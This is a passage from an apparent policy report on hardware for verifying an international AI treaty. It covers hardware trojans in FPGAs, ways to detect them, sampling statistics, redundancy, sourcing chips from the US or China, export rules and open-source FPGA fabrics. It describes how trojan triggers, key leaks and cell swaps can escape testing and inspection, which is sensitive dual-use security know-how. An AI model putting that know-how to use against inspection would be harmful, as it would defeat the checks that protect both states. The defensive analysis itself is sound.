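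A similar shortcut works for larger tables. The 64 bits of a six-input table form 2,016 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations, giving 8,064 possible two-bit triggers. Each bit has a six-digit binary address. The testers can load one configuration per digit, setting every bit to that digit of its own address, then the six opposites, then all zeros and all ones. Any two addresses differ in at least one digit, so these 14 configurations produce every combination for every pair. By the same method, 52 configurations would cover every pair among the 33 million table bits of AMD's KU15P.

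Triggers that depend on two stored bits are therefore manageable. But an attacker can use more bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of combinations. If a trojan activates on one particular 32-bit value, testers who try 1,000 values a second need up to 50 days to reach it, or up to 585 million years if the value has 64 bits. Sixty-four bits are eight bytes, so a host could fit the trigger into a short prompt. A trojan can also activate after several events in a certain order, or after counting clock ticks for months.

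Exhaustive testing is infeasible, so Mal-Sarkar and colleagues propose a statistical test. They assume that a trojan has two to four trigger bits in nearby logic blocks. The testers load random configurations into small clusters of blocks, apply many inputs, then double the cluster size and repeat. To check the outputs, they use other blocks on the same chip that they have already tested. Because the procedure is partly random, an attacker cannot easily design a trojan to evade it. Assuming a small trigger makes the testing easier, but a capable attacker has a strong reason to use a larger one.

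Logic tests also cannot detect a trojan that leaks a key through tiny changes in power consumption, however much computing time they use. These tests compare outputs, and the outputs stay correct even while the trojan is active.

### Measuring the chip from outside

Extra circuits use power even before they do any harm, so testers can look for them by keeping most of the chip idle. To check for a hidden counter in the clock manager, for example, they can run the clock while holding all other inputs constant. The ordinary logic then stops switching, but a counter keeps changing and draws current each time. The testers should measure this current with a sensor on the circuit board, because a foundry that altered the chip could also have altered its built-in sensors.

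These side-channel measurements work best on trojans that switch often. Chips of the same model vary slightly in their power use, and that variation may hide a small circuit that stays inactive until it is triggered. Better sensors help, and Skorobogatov and Woods argue that their method is fast enough to check every chip before assembly instead of a sample. However, their technique is patented, and one of them works for the company that owns it.

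Testers also need a reference they already trust to compare the measurements with. *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025), a Norwegian review of detection methods, describes the need for this reference, or "golden model", as a problem. Some newer techniques instead calculate the expected electromagnetic signals from the chip's source code. That would be useful for an open design, but vendors of commercial FPGAs do not publish their source code.

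### Imaging the silicon

Imaging can find a trojan without triggering it. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test, on four chips with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One team altered the design files in 40 places to imitate a foundry that had added or replaced logic cells. The other team ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare each cell with the file. They found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced 360 of the 517 false alarms.

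In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method and found every planted change. But they also found that some cells with different functions look the same in these images, often because one gives the opposite output of the other. Better software cannot solve this problem. The 28-nanometre library (the foundry's set of standard cells) contained five such pairs. To show the danger, they swapped just two cells in the layout of a small 28-nanometre processor, which made it treat every program as having full privileges.

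A designer laying out a new chip can avoid these cells with little drawback, but the buyer of a finished FPGA can't. Still, the example from Dorschel and colleagues would fail a simple logic test, since the processor grants forbidden requests every time. As they acknowledge, a version that waits for a trigger would need many more replacements, which would leave more to find under a microscope. Imaging and logic tests are therefore stronger together than either is alone. Special imaging methods can also show differences in doping, but applying them to a whole chip would be slow and expensive.

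None of these five chips was an FPGA, and imaging time is a serious obstacle for large FPGAs. Puschner and colleagues spent about 36 hours photographing just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, an FPGA of 100 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for about five months. Their original software would also raise about 37,000 false alarms if it performed no better than before. The FPGA's repeated fabric would make part of the analysis easier, because software could compare each tile with its neighbours and flag any that differ. Finding a change made to every tile would require comparison with a trusted layout.

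#### Methods that leave the chip working

Infrared light passes through silicon, so an inspector can look through the back of a chip without destroying it. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, did this with modified consumer cameras on chips already attached to circuit boards. The images show memory blocks and other large structures but are too coarse to show single logic gates, because each pixel covers more than a micrometre and a gate on a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall. Huang therefore recommends combining the images with a self-test built into the chip. The test should be complex enough that a trojan could fake the right answer only with a circuit large enough for the camera to detect.

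In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on the blog bunniestudios, Huang uses infrared imaging to look for hidden memory. A few extra kilobytes would not noticeably change a chip's size or power use, and a circuit could keep them invisible to software until it received a secret sequence. That would give an attacker a general foothold whose target could be chosen later. On a 22-nanometre chip, Huang could count the memory blocks and work out their approximate size, which rules out kilobytes of hidden memory. A skilled attacker inside the foundry might still hide a few dozen bytes, which is too little for a useful program but enough for a copy of a 256-bit key (32 bytes).

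Laser imaging can also show what a chip is storing. The operator varies the supply voltage while scanning a laser across the back of the silicon, and the reflected light reveals the state of individual transistors. *Chypnosis* (2025), a study of how to extract secrets, used the method on a commercial FPGA, the 28-nanometre AMD Kintex-7, whose packaging leaves the back of the silicon accessible. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to use the method to find dormant trojans without triggering them. The method can miss trojans that barely affect the stored states, and it needs a specialised microscope. Huang puts the price of a similar one at roughly a million dollars. A host with the same equipment could try to read the module's signing key, which is another reason to seal the module well.

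### How many chips to destroy

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so inspectors can use it only on a sample. If 1% of the chips in a large stock have been tampered with, inspectors have to destroy 299 chips for a 95% chance of catching at least one, since 1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95.

An attacker who expects this can alter fewer chips. Suppose only five chips in a stock of 10,000 contain a trojan, and inspectors draw 300. Each altered chip has a 97% chance of not being drawn, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.97^5 ≈ 14%. To raise this to 95%, the inspectors would have to destroy about 4,500 chips, nearly half the stock.

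But five altered chips help the attacker little unless they end up in modules. If the states also pick the chips for 100 modules at random, the chance that they pick any of the five is about 5%. Someone could still get the altered chips into modules deliberately, for instance by swapping chips after the draw or by supplying replacements later. The states should therefore seal the chips chosen for installation immediately. They could also inspect all of these chips with infrared light, which might reveal a crude substitution that inspecting only a small sample would miss.

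If a vendor has altered every chip, inspectors can find the change in one sample, provided they recognise it. Destroying another 298 chips gives them more chances to notice it, but does not show them what the circuit should look like.

All these figures also assume that inspectors find any trojan present in a chip they examine. If they find it only half the time, they need about 600 chips instead of 299 for the same 95% confidence. Because each large FPGA takes months of microscope time, they would have to choose between examining a few whole chips and examining selected parts of many.

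### Two working copies and a spare

Mal-Sarkar and colleagues accept that some trojans will escape detection and try to limit the damage with an "adapted" form of triple redundancy, which uses fewer resources because it normally runs only two of the three copies. A comparator checks that the two outputs agree. If they differ, the circuit pauses briefly and switches on the third copy to identify which of the two was wrong.

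Two identical copies might contain the same trojan and fail together. The paper therefore recommends regrouping the logic so that the lookup table values and wire routes differ between the copies. A trojan that responds to particular stored values is then unlikely to activate in both at once. The comparator and the circuit that settles disagreements are small enough to test exhaustively.

The researchers simulated the scheme for a simple 32-bit processor on an Altera Cyclone IV FPGA:

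| Version | Logic elements | Delay | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 2,082 | 18.0 ns | 29.0 mW |
| Ordinary triplication | 7,221 | 19.7 ns | 89.7 mW |
| Adapted triplication | 7,244 | 19.7 ns | 48.5 mW |

The adapted version uses 46% less power than ordinary triplication but saves no space, because the third copy still occupies part of the chip. Letting several circuits share their spares can save space. In another simulation, this cut the number of logic elements by 31%, from 3,166 to 2,184, but one spare cannot settle two disagreements at the same time.

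Designers also have to decide how much of the circuit to compare at once. Protecting each component of the processor's arithmetic unit separately took 1,940 logic elements, compared with 872 for protecting the whole unit, and raised the delay from 6.4 to 10 nanoseconds. But the smaller sections make it easier to locate a trojan.

A treaty module may not need the third copy. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues note that two are enough to show something is wrong and to stop a false result from spreading. An alarm followed by an investigation may serve the inspecting state better than a module that corrects the error and carries on. Dropping the third copy would also free about a third of the space.

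No arrangement of copies stops a trojan from stealing a key without causing a malfunction. The 2016 paper criticises ordinary triplication for this weakness, and the adapted version shares it. The copies also share a clock, a power supply and the configuration circuits, and tampering with any of these could affect both copies. Placing the copies on chips from two different vendors would remove some of these shared weaknesses.

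More recent work checks how a circuit behaves as well as its results. *Trojan-Resilient NTT* (2026) builds such checks into a circuit for a mathematical operation used in newer encryption schemes. The checks detect unusual delays and steps out of order, whether the cause is an infected fabric, a malicious bitstream or ageing. A treaty gateway could use similar checks in its hash circuits, where every packet should follow a predictable sequence. They would still miss a trojan that copies a key without disturbing that sequence.

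### What a state laboratory could do

Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues concluded that an organisation that buys FPGAs, such as an energy company, could not feasibly check them independently with any available method. In practice, buyers have to trust the vendor, and security certificates are too narrow to guarantee that the hardware has not been tampered with.

Some of the obstacles listed in the review, such as the price of the microscopes, the need for shielded rooms and the shortage of specialists, would hardly trouble a major power. The review also notes that planting a trojan takes a highly skilled and well-equipped attacker, so ordinary buyers struggle to justify the expense of looking for trojans. States that sign an AI treaty, however, would be guarding against such an attacker.

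Even a well-funded laboratory needs a reference design it can trust. Puschner and colleagues could find their planted changes because they had the layout of every cell. A state laboratory that examines a rival's FPGA without the layout has to reconstruct the circuit from images and work out what each part does. If it has the layout, it can look for differences, but it still has to understand the circuit to rule out a back door in the vendor's own design, which is realistic only for small parts.

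The review also considers it unrealistic for ordinary buyers to demand changes to a vendor's design or manufacturing process, such as built-in monitoring circuits. A government has much more influence over companies on its territory, and a treaty could oblige each state to make its vendors disclose their layouts and test commands. Honest disclosure of the commands would have revealed the ProASIC3 feature without any laboratory work. If the vendor had hidden the feature, a later discovery like that of Skorobogatov and Woods would have been evidence of a breach.

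The laboratories would make the best use of their microscopes by concentrating on the parts that every design uses. If the configuration circuits and key storage take up two square millimetres of a 28-nanometre chip, ten microscopes working at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved could photograph them on 300 chips in about three months, not counting preparation and analysis. The laboratories could then examine the whole fabric on only one or two chips, since a change to the repeated tile would appear on every chip.

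A state that finds a weakness in its rival's FPGA could keep quiet and use it, especially if the chip will sit in the rival's own data centres. Each state should therefore have its own laboratory examine chips from the same random draw. A state still couldn't rely on its rival to report a flaw, but a state that hid one couldn't count on being the only one to have found it.

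## Choosing between American and Chinese FPGA suppliers

Most large FPGA vendors are based in the United States or China, the two states most likely to need an AI treaty with each other. If the module uses a commercial chip, one side will probably have to accept a chip from a vendor in the other country.

### The American vendors and their foundries

American companies dominate. In Anlogic's *Reply to the Review Centre's Opinion Letter* (安路科技, 2026), written for the Shanghai Stock Exchange, the Chinese vendor cites market shares from the research firm Gartner. They put three American companies at 85% of world sales in 2024:

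| Vendor | Share, 2024 | Ownership | Main foundries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 52% | Listed company, which bought Xilinx in 2022 | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Altera | 25% | Intel sold 51% to the investment firm Silver Lake in 2025 | Intel for recent large chips, TSMC for many older ones |
| Lattice | 8% | Listed company | Samsung (South Korea), TSMC and others |
| Microchip | Within the other 15% | Listed company, which took over Actel's chips with Microsemi | UMC (Taiwan) for its PolarFire chips |
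| Achronix | Within the other 15% | Private company | TSMC |

At least half of world FPGA sales therefore probably depend on Taiwanese foundries. A war over Taiwan could cut off replacement modules when the United States and China most need to check on each other.

*To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks*, a July 2025 Atlantic Council report by Andrew Kidd, Celine Lee and Bruce Schneier, puts the FPGA market at about $10 billion. That is 1.4% of the $697 billion chip industry, although the report misprints the share as 0.02%. Gartner's estimates are lower, with sales falling from $9.0 billion in 2023 to $5.7 billion in 2024, partly because customers had bought too many chips during the 2022 shortage.

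Kidd and colleagues found that vendors often keep an FPGA model in production for 20 years or more, and that most FPGAs on sale use older manufacturing processes of 16 to 28 nanometres. Both findings suit a treaty, which needs replacements for many years and chips that laboratories can inspect. The small size of the market is a drawback, because they argue that a government could cut off FPGA exports with little damage to its own economy while doing real harm to its rival. They consider the chance that suppliers refuse to sell moderate, and the chance that they become unable to manufacture low. They recommend, among other measures, a government stockpile of critical models, which would fit well with buying treaty chips early.

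### The shortage of 2026

Buying early has become harder. In July 2026, *Lead Times Lengthen for the “Universal Chip”* in the Securities Times (证券时报) reported that Chinese customers had to wait about 52 weeks for imported FPGAs, up from the usual 8 to 12. AMD and Lattice had raised prices by 10% to 20% or more. A distributor told the newspaper that foreign vendors were giving most of their capacity to chips for AI data centres. On the spot market, where dealers sell existing stock, the price of one popular model had risen since January from 220 to 850 yuan, and that of another from 120 to 1,200.

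Ten thousand chips at 850 yuan each would cost 8.5 million yuan, or about $1.2 million, which would hardly deter a state. The spot market also suits a treaty because the chips already exist and the vendor does not learn who bought them. But scarcity attracts counterfeiters, and a dealer's stock may have had many previous owners. A direct order gives the buyer chips of documented origin, but it takes a year and tells the vendor who the customer is.

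### China's FPGA makers

China's vendors are much smaller than American ones. Cai (蔡, 2026), in an interview with Anlogic's general manager, reports that domestic makers hold less than 30% of the country's civilian FPGA market. Anlogic's 2025 sales were 520 million yuan, about a fiftieth of sales at the AMD division that contains the former Xilinx.

The main source on Chinese suppliers' products is TMTPost's *The Chance for Chinese FPGAs Has Come* (钛媒体, 2026). The suppliers' most advanced chips use FinFETs, transistors built as thin upright fins, which foundries introduced at about 16 nanometres.

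| Maker | Largest devices | Processes | Typical customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pango | Titan-3, about 1.3 million logic cells | 28 to 40 nm; FinFET for Titan-3 | Telecoms, including Huawei, and data centres |
| Fudan Microelectronics | Up to 4 million logic cells | Mainly 28 nm; newer FinFET chips | Largely specialised users |
| Anlogic | A FinFET series; much larger chips in development | 55 nm, 28 nm and FinFET | Industry, telecoms and servers |
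| Gowin | Small and medium chips | Older processes | Industry and consumer electronics |

TMTPost calls Titan-3 the most advanced Chinese-owned FPGA in mass production, but says Fudan has devices three times as large. A buyer would need to check whether Fudan's largest chips are available in quantity. Anlogic describes Fudan's FPGAs as mainly for "special applications", a term that in China usually covers military and aerospace work.

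The size figures also need careful comparison, because vendors count logic cells differently. AMD's KU15P has 522,720 lookup tables, but AMD advertises it as having 1.14 million logic cells. If Pango uses the same conversion, Titan-3 has roughly 600,000 lookup tables, slightly more than the KU15P.

Titan-3 matters for a treaty because it is a Chinese FPGA fast enough for a data centre's external links. IT Home (IT之家, 2026) reported that Pango launched it in July 2026 with an accelerator card that has four 25-gigabit optical ports, for a total of 100 gigabits a second. The report lists memory, network and computer interfaces but doesn't mention protection for keys or bitstreams. A state considering the chip would have to get documentation of any such protection from Pango and test the claims itself.

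#### State money and ownership

The Chinese government has supported these companies heavily. Lee, Kidd and Schneier trace the wider effort in *Reprogramming the future* (2025) to a chip investment campaign that began in 2014, and their later report names Pango, Anlogic and Gowin among the beneficiaries. China's national chip investment fund, the Big Fund, has invested in Anlogic.

Anlogic's accounts show why vendors seek outside money. It spent 66% of its 2025 revenue on research and development and lost 272 million yuan. Software staff, who write the compiler and related tools, received about 29% of its research payroll. The company expects a new chip to take two to three years to develop and another one to two years for customers to test. In August 2026 it raised 1.26 billion yuan from investors, according to a company announcement (安路科技, 2026), and assigned more than half of it to very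 large FinFET FPGAs.

According to Anlogic's *Prospectus for the 2026 Share Issue* (安路科技, 2026), the state-owned Huada Semiconductor is the largest shareholder, with 29.11% of Anlogic, and nobody controls the company. According to Fudan's half-year report (复旦微电, 2026), two state-owned companies hold 12.96% and 11.35% of Fudan. If a government and its companies act as one, as Cankaya assumes in the worst case, the size of these stakes hardly affects how far the United States can trust the chips. It matters more under American export law, which uses ownership thresholds.

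#### Who makes the silicon

FPGAs sold by Chinese companies are not always made in China. Anlogic sells 28-nanometre FPGAs made on a domestic process, but it also uses international suppliers, and its filings list reducing dependence on foreign processes as a research goal. If a Chinese company designs a chip and a Taiwanese foundry makes it, the United States has to worry mainly about the design, while China has to worry about the factory. An all-Chinese chip removes China's worry, but the United States then has to worry about both the design and the factory. Both governments should therefore ask for the foundry and process of the exact model they intend to buy.

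Buyers should also ask about production faults. In 2024 and 2025 Anlogic exchanged some of its Phoenix-series chips because a supplier's manufacturing process had deviated from the standard. The company considers the returned chips equal to normal ones if they pass a retest. That may be enough for industrial customers, but such chips could complicate an inspection. Laboratories that compare chips from the same stock might mistake an innocent deviation for tampering, or dismiss tampering as a manufacturing deviation. Buyers should at least get production dates and batch numbers, so that inspectors can compare chips within a batch.

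#### Swapping a Chinese chip for an American one

Chinese vendors market many of their chips as substitutes for imported ones. The distributor quoted by the Securities Times had found more than 50 such substitutes for customers in three months. He said they were not fully pin-compatible. An engineer may have to change the supply voltage and the surrounding circuits.

Matching pins would not be enough to let a treaty module use either country's chips, because a bitstream for an AMD chip will not work on a Pango chip. Engineers can recompile the parts of the treaty logic that use only ordinary cells, but they would have to adapt any part that uses a fixed block, such as a transceiver or a memory controller. The states should therefore choose candidate chips from both countries before they finish the logic, and use as few fixed blocks as possible.

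The compiler is a weakness of the Chinese products. Engineers most often told the same distributor that Chinese vendors should improve their design software. Anlogic reports that its software now compiles designs in half the time, but an outside engineer would still have far less experience with it than with AMD's Vivado.

### Export controls and procurement rules

American law restricts some buyers and some chips. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods or technology without a licence. The Commerce Department added several Fudan Microelectronics companies in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). According to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support and trade diversion*, it did so because Fudan produced advanced chips and supplied technology to Russian military users. The listing also covers certain goods made abroad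 with American technology, so Fudan may find it harder to use foreign foundries.

The listing restricts what Americans can send to Fudan, such as test equipment or unpublished technical advice, but it does not forbid them to buy the company's chips. Designs that anyone can read are generally exempt, which is another reason to publish the treaty logic.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) announced that Entity List restrictions would extend to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Huada's 29% stake in Anlogic would fall below that threshold even if the government listed Huada. The department suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, so buyers will need to check whether it applies again.

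Separate rules cover the chips themselves. The 2025 Commerce Control List requires a licence to export an FPGA to China if it has more than 700 ordinary inputs and outputs, or if its transceivers can together carry 500 gigabits a second or more in one direction. The KU15P exceeds the second limit, while small FPGAs for industrial equipment fall well below both.

Two governments that had agreed on a treaty could easily arrange an export licence. But the application names the chip and its final user, so China could not use a licence to buy large American FPGAs anonymously. It could instead buy chips already in the country, if it trusted the dealers, or the two states could pick chips together from a distributor's warehouse.

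From December 2027, a law passed in 2022 will bar US federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from SMIC, China's largest foundry, or from two Chinese memory makers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, has urged the government's procurement regulators to extend the restrictions to chips from more Chinese companies (FDD, 2026). Unless a treaty law made an exception, an American inspectorate might be unable to buy a Chinese FPGA made by SMIC, even for a device meant to reassure the US government.

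China has similar aims. Procurement guidelines from 2023 steer government offices towards approved domestic processors and operating systems, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips. These measures do not address FPGAs in inspection equipment, but a treaty that puts American FPGAs in Chinese data centres would go against their aim, and negotiators should expect to need an explicit exemption.

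### Matching chips to the module's functions

The module's jobs need very different amounts of circuitry, and hashing needs the most. The common hash function SHA-256 puts each 512-bit block of data through 64 rounds of mixing, so a circuit that does one round per clock tick averages 8 bits per tick. At 250 million ticks a second, it processes 2 gigabits a second. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second therefore needs 50 such circuits working on different packets.

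If each hashing circuit takes 2,000 lookup tables, hashing takes 100,000 tables, or 200,000 with duplication. Covering both directions of the link doubles that to 400,000 tables, about three quarters of the KU15P. Compilers struggle to find good routes on a chip that full, and the rest of the gateway needs space too, so one large FPGA per direction would be more practical.

The other functions are smaller or need something different:

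| Function | Main requirement | American candidates | Chinese candidates | Anonymous bulk purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and hashing traffic on a 100-gigabit link | 200,000 or more tables; 25-gigabit transceivers | AMD Kintex UltraScale+, Altera Agilex | Pango Titan-3, perhaps Fudan | Difficult |
| Sampling an 800-gigabit link between AI chips | 112-gigabit transceivers | AMD Versal Premium, Altera Agilex, Achronix Speedster7t | No clear candidate | Difficult |
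| Holding the key and signing hashes | Several thousand tables; strong key protection | Microchip PolarFire, Lattice MachXO5 | Anlogic EF2, Gowin LittleBee | Easier |
| Comparing outputs and raising an alarm | A few hundred tables | Small Lattice or Microchip chips | Anlogic EG4, Gowin | Easiest |

The Chinese candidates' transceivers are too slow for the fastest links. TMTPost gives Fudan's top speed as 32 gigabits a second per transceiver, compared with 112 for AMD and Altera. An 800-gigabit link usually has eight lanes of about 100 gigabits a second each, and a 32-gigabit transceiver cannot read them without another chip to split the signal, which would also need vetting.

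The American candidates have better-documented security. AMD and Microchip publish how their chips encrypt and authenticate bitstreams, and Microchip's PolarFire chips have built-in tamper sensors. Documentation proves little by itself, since Actel wrongly promised in its own that nobody could read out a ProASIC3's configuration. But outside researchers have spent years attacking American FPGAs, and buyers know about the flaws they found. The lack of equally well-known attacks on Chinese chips may only mean that fewer people have tried, so a state should not count it in their favour.

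#### Hiding a purchase among other customers

A treaty order is easiest to hide when many other customers buy the same model. Anlogic had shipped more than 200 million chips by 2025, so an order for 10,000 would be less than 0.005% of that total. Servers in AI data centres often carry several small or medium FPGAs on their circuit boards, according to an Anlogic engineer in Cai's *Lead Times Stretch from 8–12 Weeks to About 52* (蔡, 2026), so a treaty buyer could pass for a server manufacturer.

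Titan-3 offers no such cover yet. It is new and expensive to design into a product, and Pango probably knows most of its customers. If Pango sells 20,000 of the chips in the first year, an order for 5,000 would be a quarter of the total. Fudan has few customers, and they are often connected to the state, so an unknown foreign buyer would stand out there too. For these chips, the United States would do better to insist on choosing at random from a batch intended for Chinese customers, preferably one that also supplies the Chinese government's equipment. Tampering with such a batch would put China's own systems at risk.

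#### Choosing by what each chip handles

The supplier's nationality affects which of the module's functions is at risk. A chip from the inspecting state could expose the host's secrets, and the inspection may be unreliable if the host supplies the chip.

Some functions carry only one of these risks. A computer that stores hashes outside the building never handles the host's data, so the inspecting state can use its own chip. Equipment that decrypts requests before they reach the gateway handles the most sensitive data, and the host can use its own chip because the later checks work even if the host has tampered with that equipment.

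The hashing circuit carries both risks because it reads the host's data and produces the evidence. The states could use both countries' chips together. If they have to choose one, neither is clearly right, and they should consider which harm other measures can limit. The optical splitter lets the host see everything that leaves for the inspecting state, and random challenges later expose false hashes if the host has not kept matching data. A leak through the timing of the hashes would be harder to detect, which favours using the host's chip. But this choice is safe only if the inspecting state can independently confirm that the hashes match the traffic on the link.

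### A small, old chip or a large, recent one

Several vendors have old models still in production. Anlogic launched its EG4 series in 2016 and its EF2 series in 2018, and the two still brought in more than half of its revenue in 2025. At the other extreme, Altera's Stratix 10 GX 10M has 10.2 million logic cells and 43.3 billion transistors, about ten million times as many transistors as the 1970s processor that Kütt and Glaser used for their warhead-measuring device.

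An old chip helps more than a new chip with an old design, because the factory can still alter chips it makes today. Inspectors should therefore confirm production dates.

Small chips are also much easier to examine. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved, a microscope would photograph a 10-square-millimetre chip in 15 days, so a laboratory could check dozens of EG4s in the time it needs for a few large FPGAs. The team's only misses were on its 28-nanometre chip. No comparable public test shows how much inspectors would miss on a 7-nanometre AMD or Achronix chip.

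Small chips benefit less from random placement. With the 50 altered tables of the earlier example, the chance of a hit would be 39% on an EG4, which has about 20,000 tables, compared with 2% on the KU15P. Thorough inspection has to compensate for this, which is realistic on a chip as small as the EG4.

Older FPGAs can be less secure. Their configuration circuits may lack modern encryption, and a flaw in the silicon, like the one in the Xilinx 7-series, remains in every chip of that design. Before buying a ten-year supply of an old model, the states should have their laboratories attack it. They should also confirm that stored chips still work and that the vendor will keep supplying the compiler.

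No small, old FPGA can process a 100-gigabit link, but the module can pair one with a large FPGA. The large chip would clean and hash the traffic, then send only the hashes to the small one, which would hold the signing key. A trojan in the large chip could still produce false hashes or leak traffic, but it could not steal the signing key, because the key never enters that chip.

The connection between the two chips should be narrow and simple. If the small chip accepts only a 256-bit hash at fixed intervals and returns only a signature, testers have few kinds of message to check. The signing method should also produce exactly one valid signature for each hash. Many methods use a fresh random number each time, and a trojan could set that number to hide parts of the key in the signature.

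## Building an open FPGA that both states can inspect

Laboratories that examine a commercial FPGA seldom have the vendor's layout, so they lack a trusted reference to compare their images with. The two states could avoid this problem by making an FPGA of their own and sharing every design file. Tang (2024) says in *Open-source FPGA EDA* that making an FPGA used to take more than 100 engineers, but that teams of three to ten have since done it with open-source tools.

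These tools are called fabric generators. A generator takes a description of the logic cells, the wiring between them and the size of the array, and writes the hardware code that layout programs turn into a drawing of the chip. It also writes the data that a compiler needs, such as the position of each cell and switch and which bit of the bitstream controls it. Because both come from the same description, engineers do not have to write a new compiler for each new fabric. FABulous, from Heidelberg University, and OpenFPGA, from the University of Utah, are two open generators that have been used to make working chips.

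### From a tile map to a bitstream

A designer using FABulous lays out the array in a spreadsheet, where each entry names a tile. *Greyhound* (Moser, 2025), a master's thesis from Graz University of Technology, describes the process for one chip. Greyhound's standard logic tile holds eight cells, each with a four-input lookup table and a flip-flop. Other tiles hold memory, multipliers or connections to the pins.

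FABulous generates the hardware code for each type of tile, and the open-source program LibreLane lays out each type once. LibreLane then places copies side by side so that their pins touch, which works only if the pins on opposite edges line up. Engineers could instead lay out the whole fabric in one piece, but Moser says the computing time would grow exponentially with the fabric's size.

To put a circuit on the finished chip, an engineer runs Yosys, an open-source program that translates the circuit's source code into the cells this fabric contains. Another program, nextpnr, then assigns each cell a position and each connection a route, using the lists that FABulous generated. A short script looks up which bits produce those settings. The resulting bitstream for Greyhound is only 14,984 bytes long.

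OpenFPGA divides the work in a similar way. The designer describes the architecture in an XML file and supplies the basic circuits. OpenFPGA adds the circuits that hold the configuration and writes hardware code for the whole fabric, which engineers then verify and lay out. When someone compiles a circuit for the chip, Yosys translates it, a program called VPR places and routes it, and OpenFPGA writes the bitstream. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded OpenFPGA in 2018, according to the American chip company Zero ASIC.

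The abstract of the 2021 COSCUP conference talk *The OpenFPGA project and Open-source FPGA IPs* claims that OpenFPGA can generate the layout of an FPGA with 160,000 lookup tables within 24 hours, compared with 18 months at a vendor. The chips in Tang's list are far smaller, with 1,000 to 6,000 lookup tables.

The layout program does not have to be open. Engineers produced SOFA, a family of OpenFPGA fabrics with published layouts, using a commercial program from the American company Synopsys. China could not audit that program, but it could check the published layout against the circuit it is supposed to contain.

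### What the finished chips can do

The most detailed measurements come from SLAC, an American physics laboratory that wants reprogrammable logic inside particle detectors. In *Embedded FPGA Developments in 130nm and 28nm CMOS for Machine Learning*, Gonski, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used FABulous to design two chips, which the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made. They loaded a 16-bit counter into each and raised the clock speed step by step.

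The 130-nanometre chip ran at up to 125 MHz, but above 74 MHz the team could only write to its registers, not read them, because the output circuit took 38 nanoseconds to switch on. The 28-nanometre chip did not have this problem and ran at up to 250 MHz. The team sent random data through this chip's fabric and back for about ten minutes at each speed and found no errors. The fastest test ran at 250 megabits a second, one four-hundredth of the rate of a 100-gigabit link.

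*FPGA with Improved Routability and Robustness in 130nm CMOS* (2017) reports that a four-bit counter ran at 100 MHz on an earlier research chip, but that the designers could guarantee only 30 MHz for all their test circuits. Because a counter is an easy test, treaty logic on a similar chip would probably run closer to 30 MHz.

Several other teams have used the American foundry SkyWater or the German research institute IHP. Efabless' *EF_eFPGA* is an OpenFPGA design, and 38C3's *The Design Decisions behind the first Open-Everything FABulous FPGA* (2024) presents a chip designed and programmed entirely with open tools.

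| Chip | Process | Lookup tables | Speed or test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC, 130 nm | TSMC 130 nm | 384 | 125 MHz, measured with a counter |
| SLAC, 28 nm | TSMC 28 nm | 448 | 250 MHz, measured with a counter |
| EF_eFPGA | SkyWater 130 nm | 384 | Passed its tests from 0 to 70 °C |
| 38C3 chip | SkyWater 130 nm | 672 | Large enough for a small processor system |
| Greyhound | IHP 130 nm | 784 | 55 MHz, calculated for the processor system around the fabric |

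The largest SkyWater fabric in the FABulous chip gallery has 1,440 four-input and 180 five-input lookup tables. The largest open architecture on offer, the Platypus Z1015, has 51,840 tables. Zero ASIC (2026) released it in June 2026 as a block of FPGA fabric for other companies to build into their chips. It measures 4.8 by 4.8 millimetres on a 12-nanometre GlobalFoundries process. The company publishes the architecture, the bitstream format and the compiler, but customers have to license the block itself. The published delays are little help in judging its speed, because they are rough approximations that, according to Grossmann of Zero ASIC, do not reflect any particular manufacturing process.

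Open designs can also contain ordinary mistakes. Late in the work on Greyhound, a timing check showed that some signals would change too soon after a clock tick. Moser fixed this by rearranging the chip, but found the likely cause only after sending the design to IHP. The layout program had a bug that made it count the resistance of horizontal clock wires but ignore that of vertical ones. Moser also gave up simulating the fabric gate by gate, because most signals ended in an unknown state, and relied on simulating the hardware code instead. The finished chips run circuits on their fabric.

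Commercial vendors test every chip before they sell it, and treaty partners would need such tests too. The FABulous project was still developing bitstreams for factory tests when its leader, Koch, gave an undated talk titled *eFPGA Technologies*.

### Foundries and design kits in 2026

To lay out a chip, engineers need the foundry's process design kit, which contains design rules, transistor models and ready-made layouts for gates and memories. Foundries usually keep these kits confidential, which would limit what the two states could show each other. SkyWater released an open kit for its 130-nanometre process in 2020, and one for GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process followed in 2022. IHP has been developing one for its 130-nanometre process since 2023.

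In a talk also called *Greyhound*, Moser (2026) lists the following services, which save money by putting several customers' designs on the same wafer:

| Process | Service | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWater 130 nm | ChipFoundry | $14,950 for up to 15 mm² | 100 packaged chips |
| GlobalFoundries 180 nm | wafer.space | $8,500 for about 20 mm² | 1,000 chips on small circuit boards |
| IHP 130 nm | IHP | €1,500 or €2,800 per mm², depending on the variant | Chips from a shared run |

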